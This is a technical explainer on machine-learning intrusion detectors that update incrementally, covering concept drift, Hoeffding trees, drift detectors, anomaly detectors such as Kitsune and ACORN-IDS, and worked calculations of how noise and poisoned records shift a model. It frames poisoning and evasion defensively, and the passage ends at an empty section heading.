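# Intrusion detectors that learn incrementally: sensitivity to noise, poisoning and evasion, and how to defend them

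## What incremental learning changes in an intrusion detector

An intrusion detector is software that watches network traffic or a computer's activity and flags what looks malicious. Host-based detectors monitor one machine, typically a server. They read its logs, the calls that programs make to the operating system, and the traffic that reaches the machine. Network-based detectors read only traffic, and look for attacks on any device in the network they protect. Many detectors of both kinds now use machine learning, so engineers train a model on recorded examples instead of writing rules to separate attacks from normal activity.

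Network traffic keeps changing, and a model fitted to last spring's traffic makes more mistakes by autumn. The usual remedy is batch retraining, in which engineers periodically collect recent data, train a new model on it and replace the old one. With incremental learning, the detector instead updates its existing model as new records arrive, without retraining on the whole history. This keeps the model current but leaves less time, and sometimes none, for someone to notice that a record is wrong, atypical or planted before the model learns from it.

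### From packets to verdicts

Data cross a network in packets, each with headers (addresses, port numbers, control flags) and usually a payload. Storing every packet on a busy link takes a lot of space, and encryption hides a growing share of the payloads, so many detectors work on flows. A flow is the set of packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection, summarised as a row of features such as its duration, the number of bytes sent each way and the timing of its packets. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2020) explains that routers and switches commonly compute these records in near real time using IPFIX, a standard that grew out of Cisco's NetFlow. Flow records omit the payload's contents, so malicious database commands inside a web request may leave a record that looks like any other page visit. In a flood of requests, each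 connection is normal and only their number reveals the attack, so the features have to count recent flows as well as describe single ones.

A supervised classifier trains on traffic labelled benign or attack and learns a boundary between the two. It does well on attacks that resemble its training examples but has little basis for recognizing new ones. An anomaly detector trains only on normal traffic. It scores each new flow by its distance from that traffic and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, so it can catch attacks nobody has seen before, but it also flags a lot of harmless new traffic. To update the classifier, a person or an automated process has to supply new labels. Updating the anomaly detector requires some assurance that the new traffic is normal, because whatever the detector learns from becomes part of what it treats as normal.

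### One flow through two systems

At two in the morning, a laptop in an accounts department sends 40 megabytes to a server outside the company in a single flow lasting about ninety seconds. The flow could come from a new backup program, but in this example it is theft, and the detector classifies it as benign.

With monthly retraining, the system stores the record and leaves the model unchanged until the end of the month. If an analyst discovers the theft while working through alerts and incident reports in those weeks, he corrects the label before any model has learned from it. At the end of the month, engineers train a new model, compare it with the old one on separate test data, and install it. If nobody has discovered the theft by then, the new model learns from a wrong label, and the error affects detection for at least a month, or longer if the row stays in the dataset for later rounds.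 Engineers can still correct the error because they have the row. They can relabel it, train again, and get more or less the model they should have had. In the meantime, last month's model is still on disk.

In a system that updates after every record, or every few hundred, the theft can change the model within seconds. Analysts can't label flows that fast, so some designs wait for labels and learn late. Others use the classifier's own verdict as the label (a pseudo-label), and many anomaly detectors learn from every flow that raised no alarm. In these last two cases nobody checks the record. If the detector misses the theft, it trains on its own mistake, and the next transfer of this kind looks a little more ordinary to it. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) points to a self-updating malware detector that got worse as it retrained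 on its own unverified pseudo-labels. Although that detector did not analyze traffic, the feedback loop is the same.

How long the error affects the detector depends on its memory length, the number of past records that effectively shape the current model. The error is also harder to undo than in the monthly system. Deleting the record doesn't change the model, because the model stores parameters rather than records, and every later update started from parameters that this record had already changed. Engineers can restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the model, if they have one from before the theft and know when the theft happened. They then lose what the detector has learned since the snapshot, unless they also kept the later records and can train on them again, which is close to batch retraining.

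These two systems are extremes, and most real designs fall between them. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several intermediate strategies, ranging from retraining from scratch on each new window of data to "partial fitting", which adjusts a neural network without resetting its weights. Among the recent systems that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues review, SSF fine-tunes its model on a stored sample of records and refreshes that sample when a statistical test detects significant drift. NOCTOWL adjusts a decision tree using labels that arrive late and cover only part of the traffic. CARAVAN relies on automated labelling agents and uses a proxy for accuracy to decide when to retrain. All three adapt to live traffic, but each would check a wrong record quite differently, so a product description that calls a detector "online"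 gives little information about how it handles bad data.

### Concept drift

Engineers accept these risks because of concept drift: a change over time in the data, or in the relation between features and labels, that makes a trained model less accurate. Write x for the features of a flow and y for its label. Traffic then follows a joint distribution

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

and either factor can move. When a company adopts a new video-call program, P(x) changes: flows of a once rare shape become common, and remain harmless. When a contractor's engagement ends, P(y | x) changes. His remote login at night was maintenance in June and is a break-in in July, with every feature the same.

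Definitions of drift vary. Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva (2025), in *A Framework for Drift Detection and Adaptation*, use "concept drift" only for changes in P(y | x), such as a denial-of-service attack that switches ports and packet structure until the old rules no longer fit, and call a change in P(x) "feature drift". Zhang (2024), in *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, instead distinguishes shifts within a fixed set of features from the arrival of new features. On Windows and Android malware, Zhang found that shifts within fixed features did far more damage. A flow-based detector usually receives the same features year after year, so it mostly has to cope with this kind of drift, though the malware finding may not hold for network traffic.

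Drift in benign traffic is a problem by itself. According to *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), even subtle changes in benign traffic often lead to a sharp increase in false positives. On a network with ten million benign flows a day, an increase in the false-positive rate from 0.01% to 0.1% raises the number of false positives from 1,000 to 10,000 a day.

Drift also comes at different tempos:

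- Sudden: a company moves its mail to a cloud provider over a weekend, and on Monday thousands of internal connections have become encrypted connections to the outside.
- Gradual: staff change over to a new file-sharing tool team by team, so that old and new patterns coexist for weeks while the mix shifts.
- Incremental: the pattern itself slides, as with a nightly backup that grows by a few percent every month. (The name has nothing to do with incremental learning.)
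- Recurring: an old pattern returns, such as the payroll run at the end of each month or the exam season on a university network.

A drift detector is a statistical test applied to the stream or the model's errors. It can detect a change in P(x) without labels, but a change in P(y | x) alone leaves the distribution of traffic unchanged, so detecting it requires labels. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues stress that a drift alarm indicates a change in distribution but does not establish whether a particular new model would perform better than the deployed one.

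### Stability against adaptability

A detector that adapts quickly follows real drift closely, but it also follows noise and manipulation, because a few new records rarely show which of the three produced them. A detector that adapts slowly averages out the noise but stays wrong for longer after a real change. Another drawback of fast adaptation is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a model learns only from new data. After a quarter without a worm, for example, the model may no longer recognise one. This is especially harmful when drift recurs, because the model then needs the knowledge it has lost. Combining older and newer models, or mixing a stored sample of past records (a replay buffer) into each update, reduces the trade-off but does not remove it.

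Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compared a policy of always deploying the newly trained model with one of never adapting. Always deploying did worse in some controlled set-ups. They traced the average loss to two handicaps of the new model, which had to use feature scaling built for its predecessor and had about a quarter of the training data. In thirteen replays of real traffic in its original order, always deploying never did worse than never adapting. This is decent evidence that updates pose little risk under ordinary drift. However, the new models were retrained in full rather than updated record by record, and recorded traffic cannot react to the detector as an attacker can.

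### Noise, passing disturbances, evasion and poisoning

Discussions of robustness often run together four things that call for different tests and different defences.

Random noise is any error in features or labels that nobody introduced to harm the detector. For example, an overloaded sensor may drop packets, so that the flow record shows only half the bytes, or a tired analyst may click the wrong label.

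A short-lived legitimate disturbance, such as a data migration or a fire drill, can produce accurate records with correct labels that describe only a temporary situation. Molina-Coronado and colleagues note that a detector at the core of a network is affected when a new device connects on any segment, while one on a lower-level switch is exposed to fewer such changes but misses attacks elsewhere. These disturbances are common in practice. Zhang cites interviews with 20 members of security operations centres, the teams that handle alerts, who tended to attribute most false positives to "benign triggers", which are alerts that fired correctly on behaviour with a legitimate explanation. If the team closes such an alert and feeds it back into training as benign, the label is correct but may still make the detector worse, because the next similar flow could be an attack.

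The other two involve an adversary, and the standard terms for them come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US standards agency NIST issued in March 2025. The taxonomy does not cover failures without an adversary, so it has no terms for the first two. NIST (2026) announced a new draft, SP 2400-102, on November 9 and is taking comments until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems (AI systems that take actions on their own). The definitions below come from the 2025 edition, which is still the latest finished version.

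In evasion, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and modifies a sample at deployment time so that the model misclassifies it. An attacker stealing data might split the transfer into small pieces or pad the packets, but the packets must remain valid and the theft must still work. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods borrowed from domains such as images tend to produce traffic that could not exist.

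Poisoning is an attack on the training stage. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, targeted poisoning changes how it classifies a few chosen samples, and backdoor poisoning makes it misclassify anything that carries a chosen pattern. In the earliest known example, from 2006, researchers sent suspicious flows with fake regularities to a program that generated signatures of computer worms, which caused it to produce faulty signatures. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a case very close to incremental learning. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their detectors on data from daily operation, because the readings drift as the plant does. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during that period, and the detector later fails to detect the real attack.

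The taxonomy treats training and deployment as separate stages and divides an attacker's control over data the same way. "Training data control" means inserting or modifying training samples, and "testing data control" means altering the deployed model's input. An incremental detector trains on the traffic it is classifying, so an attacker who can only send packets may have both. This matters most for backdoors, which according to Vassilev and colleagues are the only attacks in the literature that require both kinds of control, because the attacker must first teach the model a pattern and then use it. The attacker's success still depends on how the samples are labeled. "Label limit" is the taxonomy's term for cases where the attacker controls the samples but not their labels, and poisoning under that limit is called "clean-label".

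| What the attacker can do | NIST capability | Monthly retraining on checked data | Update after each record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send traffic | Testing data control, plus training data control once the model learns from the traffic | Evasion at once; poisoning only if the flows survive the checks | Evasion and clean-label poisoning, possibly with the same flows |
| Influence labels | Training data control without the label limit | Has to deceive the analysts or the labelling tool | With pseudo-labels, any flow that the model already accepts earns the label "benign" |
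| Write to stored data | Training data control; model control if the store holds parameters | Can alter the dataset or the model file between rounds | Can alter the replay buffer, or the snapshots that engineers would restore |

Two other attacker capabilities matter less often here. Source code control is the ability to tamper with the learning software or its libraries. Query access is the ability to submit inputs and see the detector's verdicts. An intruder who can tell which of his connections get blocked has a crude form of query access.

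### Five public datasets

Researchers rarely get to attack a working company network, so much of the published evidence comes from public datasets. Five datasets, none of them recent, are especially common.

- NSL-KDD (2009) is a cleaned selection from a 1999 competition dataset. The University of New Brunswick in Canada released it, but the traffic goes back to a 1998 simulation of a US Air Force network.
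- UNSW-NB15 (2015) comes from the University of New South Wales in Canberra, whose researchers used a commercial traffic generator to mix normal activity with nine families of attack.
- CICIDS2017 (2017) is the work of the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, and contains flows with 85 features and 14 types of attack.
- IoTID20 (2020) holds flows from a smart-home network, with attacks on devices such as a speaker and a camera.
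- SWaT (2015) contains sensor and actuator readings from a small working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks.

The most popular of these datasets have known flaws. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues report annotation errors, duplicated flows and inconsistencies in CICIDS2017, which can make results look better than they are. They removed the duplicates and corrected a known mislabelling of port scans before using it. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues worked with CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and a third dataset, ToN-IoT. When they audited their experiments, they found identical feature vectors in parts of the data that were supposed to be separate, so they removed the overlap and repeated the central tests. Experiments that measure sensitivity to noise on such data start with some labels already wrong.

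## Choosing how the detector updates

The harm that a bad record can do depends on what the detector keeps of it. If the theft of 40 megabytes from the accounts department is entered as a benign flow, an incremental decision tree adds it to its counts, a neural network slightly alters its weights, and a replay buffer stores the record itself. The designs also differ in the labels they need, which in practice often decides the choice.

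### Decision trees that grow with the traffic

A decision tree puts a flow through a series of tests, such as whether it lasted longer than a minute, until it reaches a leaf that holds a verdict. Conventional learners choose each test by comparing all the features over the whole training set, so they have to store that set. Domingos and Hulten, in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, described a tree that reads each record once and then discards it. Each leaf stores only the number of benign and malicious records seen there for each value of each feature. A new record passes down to one leaf and adds one to the counts it matches. The algorithm uses these counts to calculate how well each feature would separate the two classes, usually as information gain, and how far the best feature leads the second best.

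With few records, that lead may be luck. The Hoeffding bound limits how much of it can be. If a quantity has range R and n independent observations of it have a certain average, then with probability 1 − δ the true mean is at most ε below that average, where

ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The leaf splits into a new test once the lead exceeds ε. With two classes, information gain in bits runs from 0 to 1, so R = 1. For δ = 10⁻⁷, ln(1/δ) is about 16.1, and

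- at n = 200, ε = √(16.1 / 400) ≈ 0.20;
- at n = 2,000, ε = √(16.1 / 4,000) ≈ 0.063.

After 200 records, then, only a very strong feature can cause a split, but after 2,000 a much weaker one can. Greater certainty takes few extra records, since making δ a thousand times smaller for a lead of 0.1 requires only 345 more. Domingos and Hulten also proved that a tree grown this way stays close to the one a batch learner would build from unlimited data. If p is the chance that a record reaching a given level of the tree ends in a leaf there, the expected share of records that take different paths through the two trees is at most δ/p. With p = 1% and the δ above, that is at most one record in 100,000.

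The proof assumes that the distribution of the stream never changes, but the distribution of network traffic does. It also treats information gain as an average over the records at a leaf. Statisticians later pointed out that it isn't one, so ε is a rule of thumb and not a guarantee. The bound also covers only sampling error, so if a steady share of the labels is wrong, more records make the wrong split more likely. To save time on near-ties, the published system splits on the leading attribute once ε falls below a set value. With the common setting of 0.05 and the δ above, this happens after about 3,200 records at the leaf, however small the lead, so an attacker can decide a nearly tied split by planting a few records.

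The mislabelled theft adds one to the benign counts in a single leaf, which does little harm by itself. But the original tree never revises a split. *Mining time-changing data streams* (Hulten, Spencer and Domingos, 2001) addressed this with a tree that grows an alternative subtree wherever an old one becomes questionable, and swaps it in when it becomes more accurate. The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree works similarly, with a drift detector called ADWIN attached to its nodes. When errors rise at one node, the tree starts a replacement for that branch alone. This gives bad data a second way to do harm, because wrong labels raise the measured error and can make the tree discard a sound branch.

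Adaptive Random Forest grows several such trees and combines their predictions by vote. *An incremental hybrid adaptive network-based IDS in Software Defined Networks* (Alqahtani, 2024) used seven trees. Each tree has its own drift detector with two thresholds: a warning starts a new tree in the background, and confirmed drift replaces the old tree with the new one. To make the trees differ, the algorithm restricts each leaf to a random subset of the features, and each tree gives every new record a random weight drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6. A tree skips a record only when the weight is zero, which happens about once in 400 draws. Nearly every tree therefore learns from the mislabelled theft, on average as if it had happened six times, so the vote protects less against bad labels than one might expect from seven trees.

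All these trees need a label for every record they train on. They can classify an unlabeled flow, but they can't learn from it.

### Drift detectors that trigger the update

The drift detectors inside these trees also work beside any other model, where they decide when to replace all of it. The oldest of the three common ones is DDM, from Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. Let p be the share of errors among the i records since the last reset, and s = √(p(1 − p)/i) its standard deviation. DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and then applies two rules:

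- warning when p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min;
- drift when p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min.

If the error falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm. If the error reaches the drift level, the system trains a new model on the records collected since the warning and drops the old one.

Suppose a detector has classified 10,000 flows with a 2% error rate, its lowest so far. Then s_min is 0.0014, the warning level is 0.0228 and the drift level is 0.0242. Fourteen errors in a row trigger a warning and 28 signal drift, at which point the new model has fifteen records to learn from. An incremental learner can continue training from there, but it will be a very poor detector for a while. After a million flows at the same error rate, drift takes about 285 errors in a row, so DDM reacts more slowly the longer the error rate has been stable. DDM counts an error whenever the verdict and the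 label disagree, whether the model missed a new attack or an analyst wrongly closed a batch of alerts.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets and on Australian electricity prices, none of them network traffic. The gains varied widely. A neural network's final error fell from 35.1% to 0.2% on one artificial dataset, while a decision tree's fell only from 49.1% to 46.5% on another.

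EDDM measures the distance between errors, which helps with gradual drift. According to *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, a documentation page for the Python data-stream library scikit-multiflow, EDDM adds the average number of records between two errors to twice the standard deviation, then divides this sum by the highest value it has reached. A ratio below 0.95 is a warning, and below 0.90 it is drift. If the highest sum was 150, from an average of 50 records and a standard deviation of 50, EDDM reports drift when the sum drops below 135, for example when both numbers fall just below 45. Wrong labels scattered thinly over a long period could produce a change this small.

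ADWIN ("adaptive windowing") keeps a window of recent values and compares its older part with its newer part at many possible cut points. With n₀ values in the older part, n₁ in the newer and n in total, it finds drift when

|mean₀ − mean₁| ≥ √(ln(4/δ′) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and δ′ = δ/n.

Dividing δ by n corrects for testing many cuts. When the error rates on either side of a cut differ enough, ADWIN drops the oldest values and tests again, so the window shrinks after a change and grows while the error rate is stable. In a window of 2,000 flows with δ = 0.002, a cut in the middle gives m = 500, and the error rates of the two halves must differ by about 12 percentage points. If only the last 100 flows are unusual, the cut that isolates them gives m = 95, and the difference must be about 28 points. A short burst must therefore change the error rate more than a lasting shift would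 to trigger ADWIN. Widely used implementations apply a variant that accounts for the variance and reacts sooner when errors are rare.

DDM and EDDM need the true label of every record they count. ADWIN accepts any bounded number, so engineers can also apply it to anomaly scores, where it needs no labels. Alqahtani compared seven drift detectors that monitor the error rate, including these three, on DAPT 2020, a dataset of slow, stealthy attacks. Accuracy was between 98.4% and 98.7% with all seven, so the choice among them made little difference on that data. A method that compares the distribution of the traffic, without labels, reached only 83%.

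Nixon, Sedky and Hassan, in *Practical Application of Machine Learning based Online Intrusion Detection*, measured how much a drift detector helps a simple model. On the ten-class UNSW-NB15 dataset, naive Bayes, a basic statistical classifier, scored 31.9% without a drift detector, 77.2% with DDM and 81.9% with a later variant of DDM. A Hoeffding Adaptive Tree scored 83.0% but used nine times as much memory as naive Bayes with the DDM variant (1,331 against 147 kilobytes). The test supplied the correct label right after each prediction, which doesn't happen on a real network.

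They also discuss "global replacement", in which a model trained on a few recent records replaces one trained on many. One remedy is to keep the old model on standby, and the adaptive trees avoid the problem by replacing only a branch. False alarms from drift detectors make the problem more serious. Tosi and Theobald, who propose their own detector, report that the best existing ones still have high false-positive rates and so cause a lot of needless retraining.

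### Anomaly detectors that train online

Kitsune, which researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel published in 2018, is perhaps the best-known "online" anomaly detector for network traffic. With each packet, a feature extractor updates running statistics about packet sizes and timing for each sender and each pair of endpoints, giving older packets less weight over seconds or minutes. The resulting 115 numbers go to an ensemble of small autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and try to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic rebuilds it more accurately than unfamiliar traffic, so its reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. Kitsune first groups features that vary together and gives each group its own autoencoder. Another autoencoder takes all their errors as input, and its own error is the final score.

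During training, Kitsune updates its autoencoders once for each packet and then discards the packet, so it needs neither labels nor stored traffic. In the published design, the autoencoders' weights stay fixed after training, and only the running statistics in the feature extractor continue to change. "Online" refers to how Kitsune trains and how fast it scores packets. A company that installs it to keep up with drift will get a static model. Fixed weights also limit poisoning to the training period. Kitsune assumes that all traffic in that period is benign, so it learns to treat the activity of an intruder who is already inside as normal. An intruder who arrives later cannot change the weights, but may benefit when drift in benign traffic overwhelms analysts with false alarms.

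Other designs keep learning. Alqahtani pairs his forest with an online version of the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal traffic and adjusts it slightly with each new record or small batch. Stream clustering summarises dense regions of traffic as clusters and updates the summaries as flows arrive. Self-organising networks similarly add units for new patterns. Nixon and colleagues tested two clustering methods that set sparse points aside as noise. Both reached an F1 score of 92% on KDD Cup 1999, the competition dataset behind NSL-KDD, but only 59% and 64% on UNSW-NB15. (F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct.) They warn that such methods may treat rare attacks as noise and delete them from the model.

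In detectors that train on whatever they accept, the missed theft widens the boundary of normal traffic.

### Why neural networks forget

A neural network classifier that learns from live traffic usually does so by fine-tuning. For each new record or small batch it computes a loss L, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and takes one step downhill:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old),

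where w stands for the weights and η is the learning rate. The network stores no records. The mislabelled theft shifts every weight that contributed to its verdict slightly towards "benign", and so affects other flows that use the same weights.

Forgetting has the same cause. All the network's knowledge shares one set of weights, and the loss covers only the current batch, so nothing prevents an update that lowers the error on that batch but leaves the network unable to recognize a worm it learned months earlier.

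One remedy adds a penalty to the loss. In elastic weight consolidation, the best-known version, the network minimises

L(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the value of weight i after earlier training, Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier results depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Important weights become stiff and unimportant ones stay free. The method stores two numbers per weight and no traffic, which suits companies that may not keep records. But the penalty protects whatever the network learned earlier, including what it learned from bad labels.

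The other main remedy is the replay buffer, which works for all kinds of neural networks, including transformers. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* uses a selective form of replay to detect attacks on optical cables. The detector updates on batches of 100 samples. When its accuracy on a batch falls below a threshold, such as 90%, the system replaces benign samples with stored attack samples until the batch is half benign and half attack. This cut the average time to readapt to a returning attack by 37%. The study measures optical signals rather than network flows, and it assumes that operators correct the labels of missed attacks before the update.

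Buffers have a fixed size, so the detector needs a rule for which records to keep. Reservoir sampling gives every record seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. If the buffer holds 10,000 records and the stream has contained ten million, that chance is 0.1%. If 2% of the stream is mislabelled, about 200 of the records in the buffer will be mislabelled. A record in the buffer today has a 50% chance of still being there when the stream has doubled in length, which takes another year if the detector has been running for one. The detector may train on the record repeatedly before it is replaced.

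### Learning from normal traffic only

Attack labels are scarce, so researchers have tried to combine continual learning with anomaly detection. *CND-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2025) presented such a system, and *ACORN-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) extended it to the case where normal traffic changes as well. Both systems use a small set of traffic known to be normal (the clean set) and a much larger unlabelled stream that contains some attacks.

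ACORN-IDS updates in these steps:

1. It sorts the unlabelled stream into clusters of similar flows.
2. If a cluster lies nearest to at least one clean record, every flow in it gets the pseudo-label "normal". All other clusters get "anomalous".
3. An autoencoder trains on these flows. Part of its loss rewards faithful reconstruction, and part of it pulls flows with the same pseudo-label together and pushes the two groups apart.
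4. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most, fits the clean records after the autoencoder has encoded them. A new flow's anomaly score is the error that remains when these directions alone describe it.
5. The alarm threshold is the mean score plus two standard deviations, measured on a fifth of the clean set that the system holds back for this purpose.

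Two reservoirs, each holding up to 10,000 records, carry clean records and pseudo-labelled flows over to later updates. CND-IDS kept earlier versions of its autoencoder instead of reservoirs, and penalised the current version when its encoding of a flow moved away from theirs.

On five datasets with changing normal traffic and changing attacks, ACORN-IDS had the best or nearly the best average F1, 18% above its closest rival. Its F1 on earlier tasks barely fell, with a reported average change of −0.7 points. The printed formula divides the summed changes on four earlier tasks by ten, but the corrected drop would still be less than two points. On attacks not yet seen in training, however, ACORN-IDS averaged an F1 of 57.2%, compared with 58.7% for SLAD, an ordinary anomaly detector that the experimenters refitted on the same clean records, and 55.6% for principal component analysis alone. On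 CICIDS2017, ACORN-IDS scored 28.6% and SLAD 52.5%. So much of the performance on new attacks seems to come from the clean data, with little added by the more elaborate learning from the stream.

This approach depends heavily on the clean set. In the experiments, the clean set is chosen using the datasets' own labels. CND-IDS set aside 10% of all normal records, which is about 227,000 flows in CICIDS2017, a dataset with known labelling errors. ACORN-IDS draws a new clean set for every task, so on a live network someone would have to confirm that new traffic is clean each time normal traffic has changed, which is when it is hardest to judge. Alqahtani notes that patient attackers may stay in a network for months or years, and traffic recorded from such a network will include theirs.

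If the theft gets into the clean set, that one record is enough in the second step to make a whole cluster of similar thefts "normal". The principal components also shift to fit it, and if it falls in the held-back fifth, it raises the alarm threshold. The reservoirs then carry it into later updates. Recomputing the stored pseudo-labels with the current model is an unpromising fix, because performance dropped severely when Fuhrman and colleagues tried it for other reasons. They did not test ACORN-IDS with attacks in the clean set, so how quickly it fails is unknown.

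The threshold causes false alarms even when the clean set really is clean. If scores follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of benign flows exceed it, so a network with ten million benign flows a day would produce 230,000 false alarms daily.

### Labels from another model

INSOMNIA, from 2021, was an early attempt to keep a network intrusion detector current using pseudo-labels. A neural network is first trained on a labelled dataset. As new traffic arrives, the system selects the flows the network is least certain about, and a second, much simpler classifier assigns each flow to the class whose average flow it most resembles. The network then updates on these flows without waiting for an analyst to label them.

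Uncertain flows are a sensible choice for training because the network has most to learn from them. An independent check would also be most valuable for these flows, but the only check here is a comparison with two averages. If a data theft looks more like a typical backup than a typical attack, it gets the label "benign", and the network learns that label. In ACORN-IDS, the labels come from clusters, and an attacker can also influence them by sending traffic.

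### What speaks for batch retraining

Detectors must be updated after deployment. In *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on CICIDS2017 and tested it on that dataset's 2018 successor, where its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.61. The two datasets come from test networks of very different sizes, so the drop may reflect the change of network as well as the passage of time. Their result on traffic from a real internet provider is stronger evidence, since the F1 of a model trained on July traffic fell from 0.96 to 0.687 in August.

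Yet most detectors in the literature train in batches. Miani, Bernardo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Stream-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, cite an earlier count of 54 out of 70, and they consider batch training a poor match for live traffic, which never stops and keeps changing. Horchulhack, Viegas and Andreoni Lopez, in *A Stream Learning Intrusion Detection System for Concept Drifting Network Traffic*, write that collecting new traffic, labelling it and training a model may take days or even weeks, and that the old model stays in service until then.

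Their own experiment suggests that training is the smallest part of this delay. They let an attacker move from port scans to other kinds of scanning every ten minutes, and updated two classifiers once a minute: a Hoeffding tree and gradient boosting (a standard batch method). Both classifiers received correct labels within a minute and recovered as soon as an update included the new traffic. Frequent batch retraining can therefore keep up with drift about as well as an incremental tree when labels arrive promptly, and the tree has nothing to learn from when they don't. Incremental learning mainly reduces the computing and storage that a supervised detector needs.

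To reduce the labelling, Horchulhack and colleagues added a one-class model that passes on only flows unlike the earlier training data. With a strict setting, the system reached 95.5% accuracy while an expert labelled 48% of the events. With a looser setting, the expert labelled 60% and accuracy fell to 94.5%. Even 48% is far more than analysts can label in practice. On the network with ten million flows a day, it means 4.8 million labels, while five analysts who each label 200 flows a day would produce 1,000. Nixon and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer labels, because it uses them only to confirm a suspected drift. It reached 89% accuracy on NSL-KDD with 7.9% of the data labelled, which would still be 790,000 flows a day on that network.

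Because analysts can label so few flows, it matters which ones they label. Gupta and colleagues fit one statistical model to the old training data and another to the new traffic, then send analysts the flows that are typical of the new traffic but not of the old data. A generative model then produces synthetic examples of rare attacks, and the classifier retrains on all the data. This raised F1 on the 2018 data from 0.60 to 0.86, but some rare attacks remained hard to detect, with infiltration at only 0.30. The generator can also turn one mislabelled example of a rare attack into many synthetic ones.

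Batch retraining also allows several passes over the data, which a deep network normally needs, as Miani and colleagues point out, while a stream allows only one. Engineers can balance the classes and remove duplicates before they train. If labels arrive late, waiting for them adds little delay and leaves time for corrections to come in. For a supervised detector on a company network, retraining every night or every week on checked labels is therefore the better default. Incremental updates are easier to justify on small devices that cannot store traffic, and in anomaly detectors whose normal traffic changes faster than anyone could assemble a new training set.

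| Design | Data and labels needed | Speed of adaptation | Main point of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | Each record once, with a label; stores counts | Slow; splits are permanent | Wrong labels at a leaf that is about to split |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, Adaptive Random Forest | As above, with labels soon after the verdict | Fast after a detected change | Wrong labels, which also trigger replacement of a branch or tree |
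| Any model with DDM or EDDM | Labels for every record counted | Sudden, after an alarm | Bursts of errors; the few records behind the new model |
| Kitsune as published | Benign traffic for the training period, no labels | None afterwards | An intruder present during training |
| Anomaly detector that trains on accepted traffic | No labels | Continuous | Any attack that stays below the alarm threshold |
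| Neural network with replay buffer | Labels and stored records | Fast, with less forgetting | The buffer, which repeats a bad record for a long time |
| ACORN-IDS | Fresh clean traffic for each update, plus an unlabelled stream | One update per change in traffic | The clean set |
| INSOMNIA | A labelled start, then none | Fast | The classifier that supplies the labels |
| Batch retraining | A labelled dataset for each round | Days to weeks, mostly for labelling | Errors that survive the checks |

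## Calculating how far bad data can move the model

For most of the designs above, engineers can't calculate how far a bad record will shift later verdicts, but they can for the simplest anomaly detector, which keeps an average of normal traffic and flags anything too far from it. The short calculation shows why adapting quickly also makes a detector more sensitive to bad records.

### Noise and lag in a running average

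Let c be the average that the detector stores for one feature, such as upload size, and x the value in a new record. The update is

c′ = (1 − η)c + ηx,

where the learning rate η lies between 0 and 1. A record that arrived k updates ago has a weight of η(1 − η)ᵏ in the current average. The last 1/η records together hold about 63% of the weight, so 1/η is a fair measure of memory length.

Suppose first that the traffic doesn't change, and that each x is the true mean plus an independent random error with variance σ². Let V be the variance of c. An update multiplies the old average by 1 − η, which multiplies its variance by (1 − η)², and the new record adds η²σ². After many updates V stays the same from one record to the next, so

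V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ², which gives V = ησ² / (2 − η).

Now leave out the noise and let the traffic drift, with x rising by d at each record. The average ends up rising at the same pace, a constant distance L behind. Each new record then lies L + d above the old average, and the update closes a share η of that gap:

L = (1 − η)(L + d), which gives L = d(1 − η) / η.

| | η = 0.01 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
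| Memory length | about 100 records | about 1,000 records |
| Noise in the average (standard deviation) | 0.071σ | 0.022σ |
| Lag behind a trend of d per record | 99d | 999d |
| Shift towards 50 identical outliers in a row | 39% of the distance | 5% of the distance |

The faster setting lets through three times as much noise, and the slower one trails ten times as far behind a trend. Which is better depends on the drift. For small η, the mean squared error is roughly ησ²/2 + d²/η², which is lowest at η = (2d/σ)^(2/3). If the traffic drifts by d = σ/10,000 per record, the best η is about 0.0034, which gives noise of 0.041σ and a lag of 0.029σ. Engineers seldom know d, and it changes. ADWIN's adjustable window in effect chooses η automatically.

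The noise formula assumes independent errors, but network flows come in bursts. If neighbouring records have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically with distance, the noise at η = 0.01 rises from 0.071σ to about 0.30σ. Errors in the same direction don't average out at any learning rate. If an overloaded sensor loses half the bytes in a tenth of all flows, the average settles 5% too low, and a smaller η only makes it reach that level more slowly.

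The time a memory covers also depends on how fast records arrive. On a network with ten million flows a day, about 116 arrive every second, so a memory of 1,000 records covers less than nine seconds. A data migration that dominates the traffic for a minute would displace nearly all the earlier traffic from the average. For a memory of about a day on this network, η would have to be around 0.0000001.

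### When the attacker supplies all the training data

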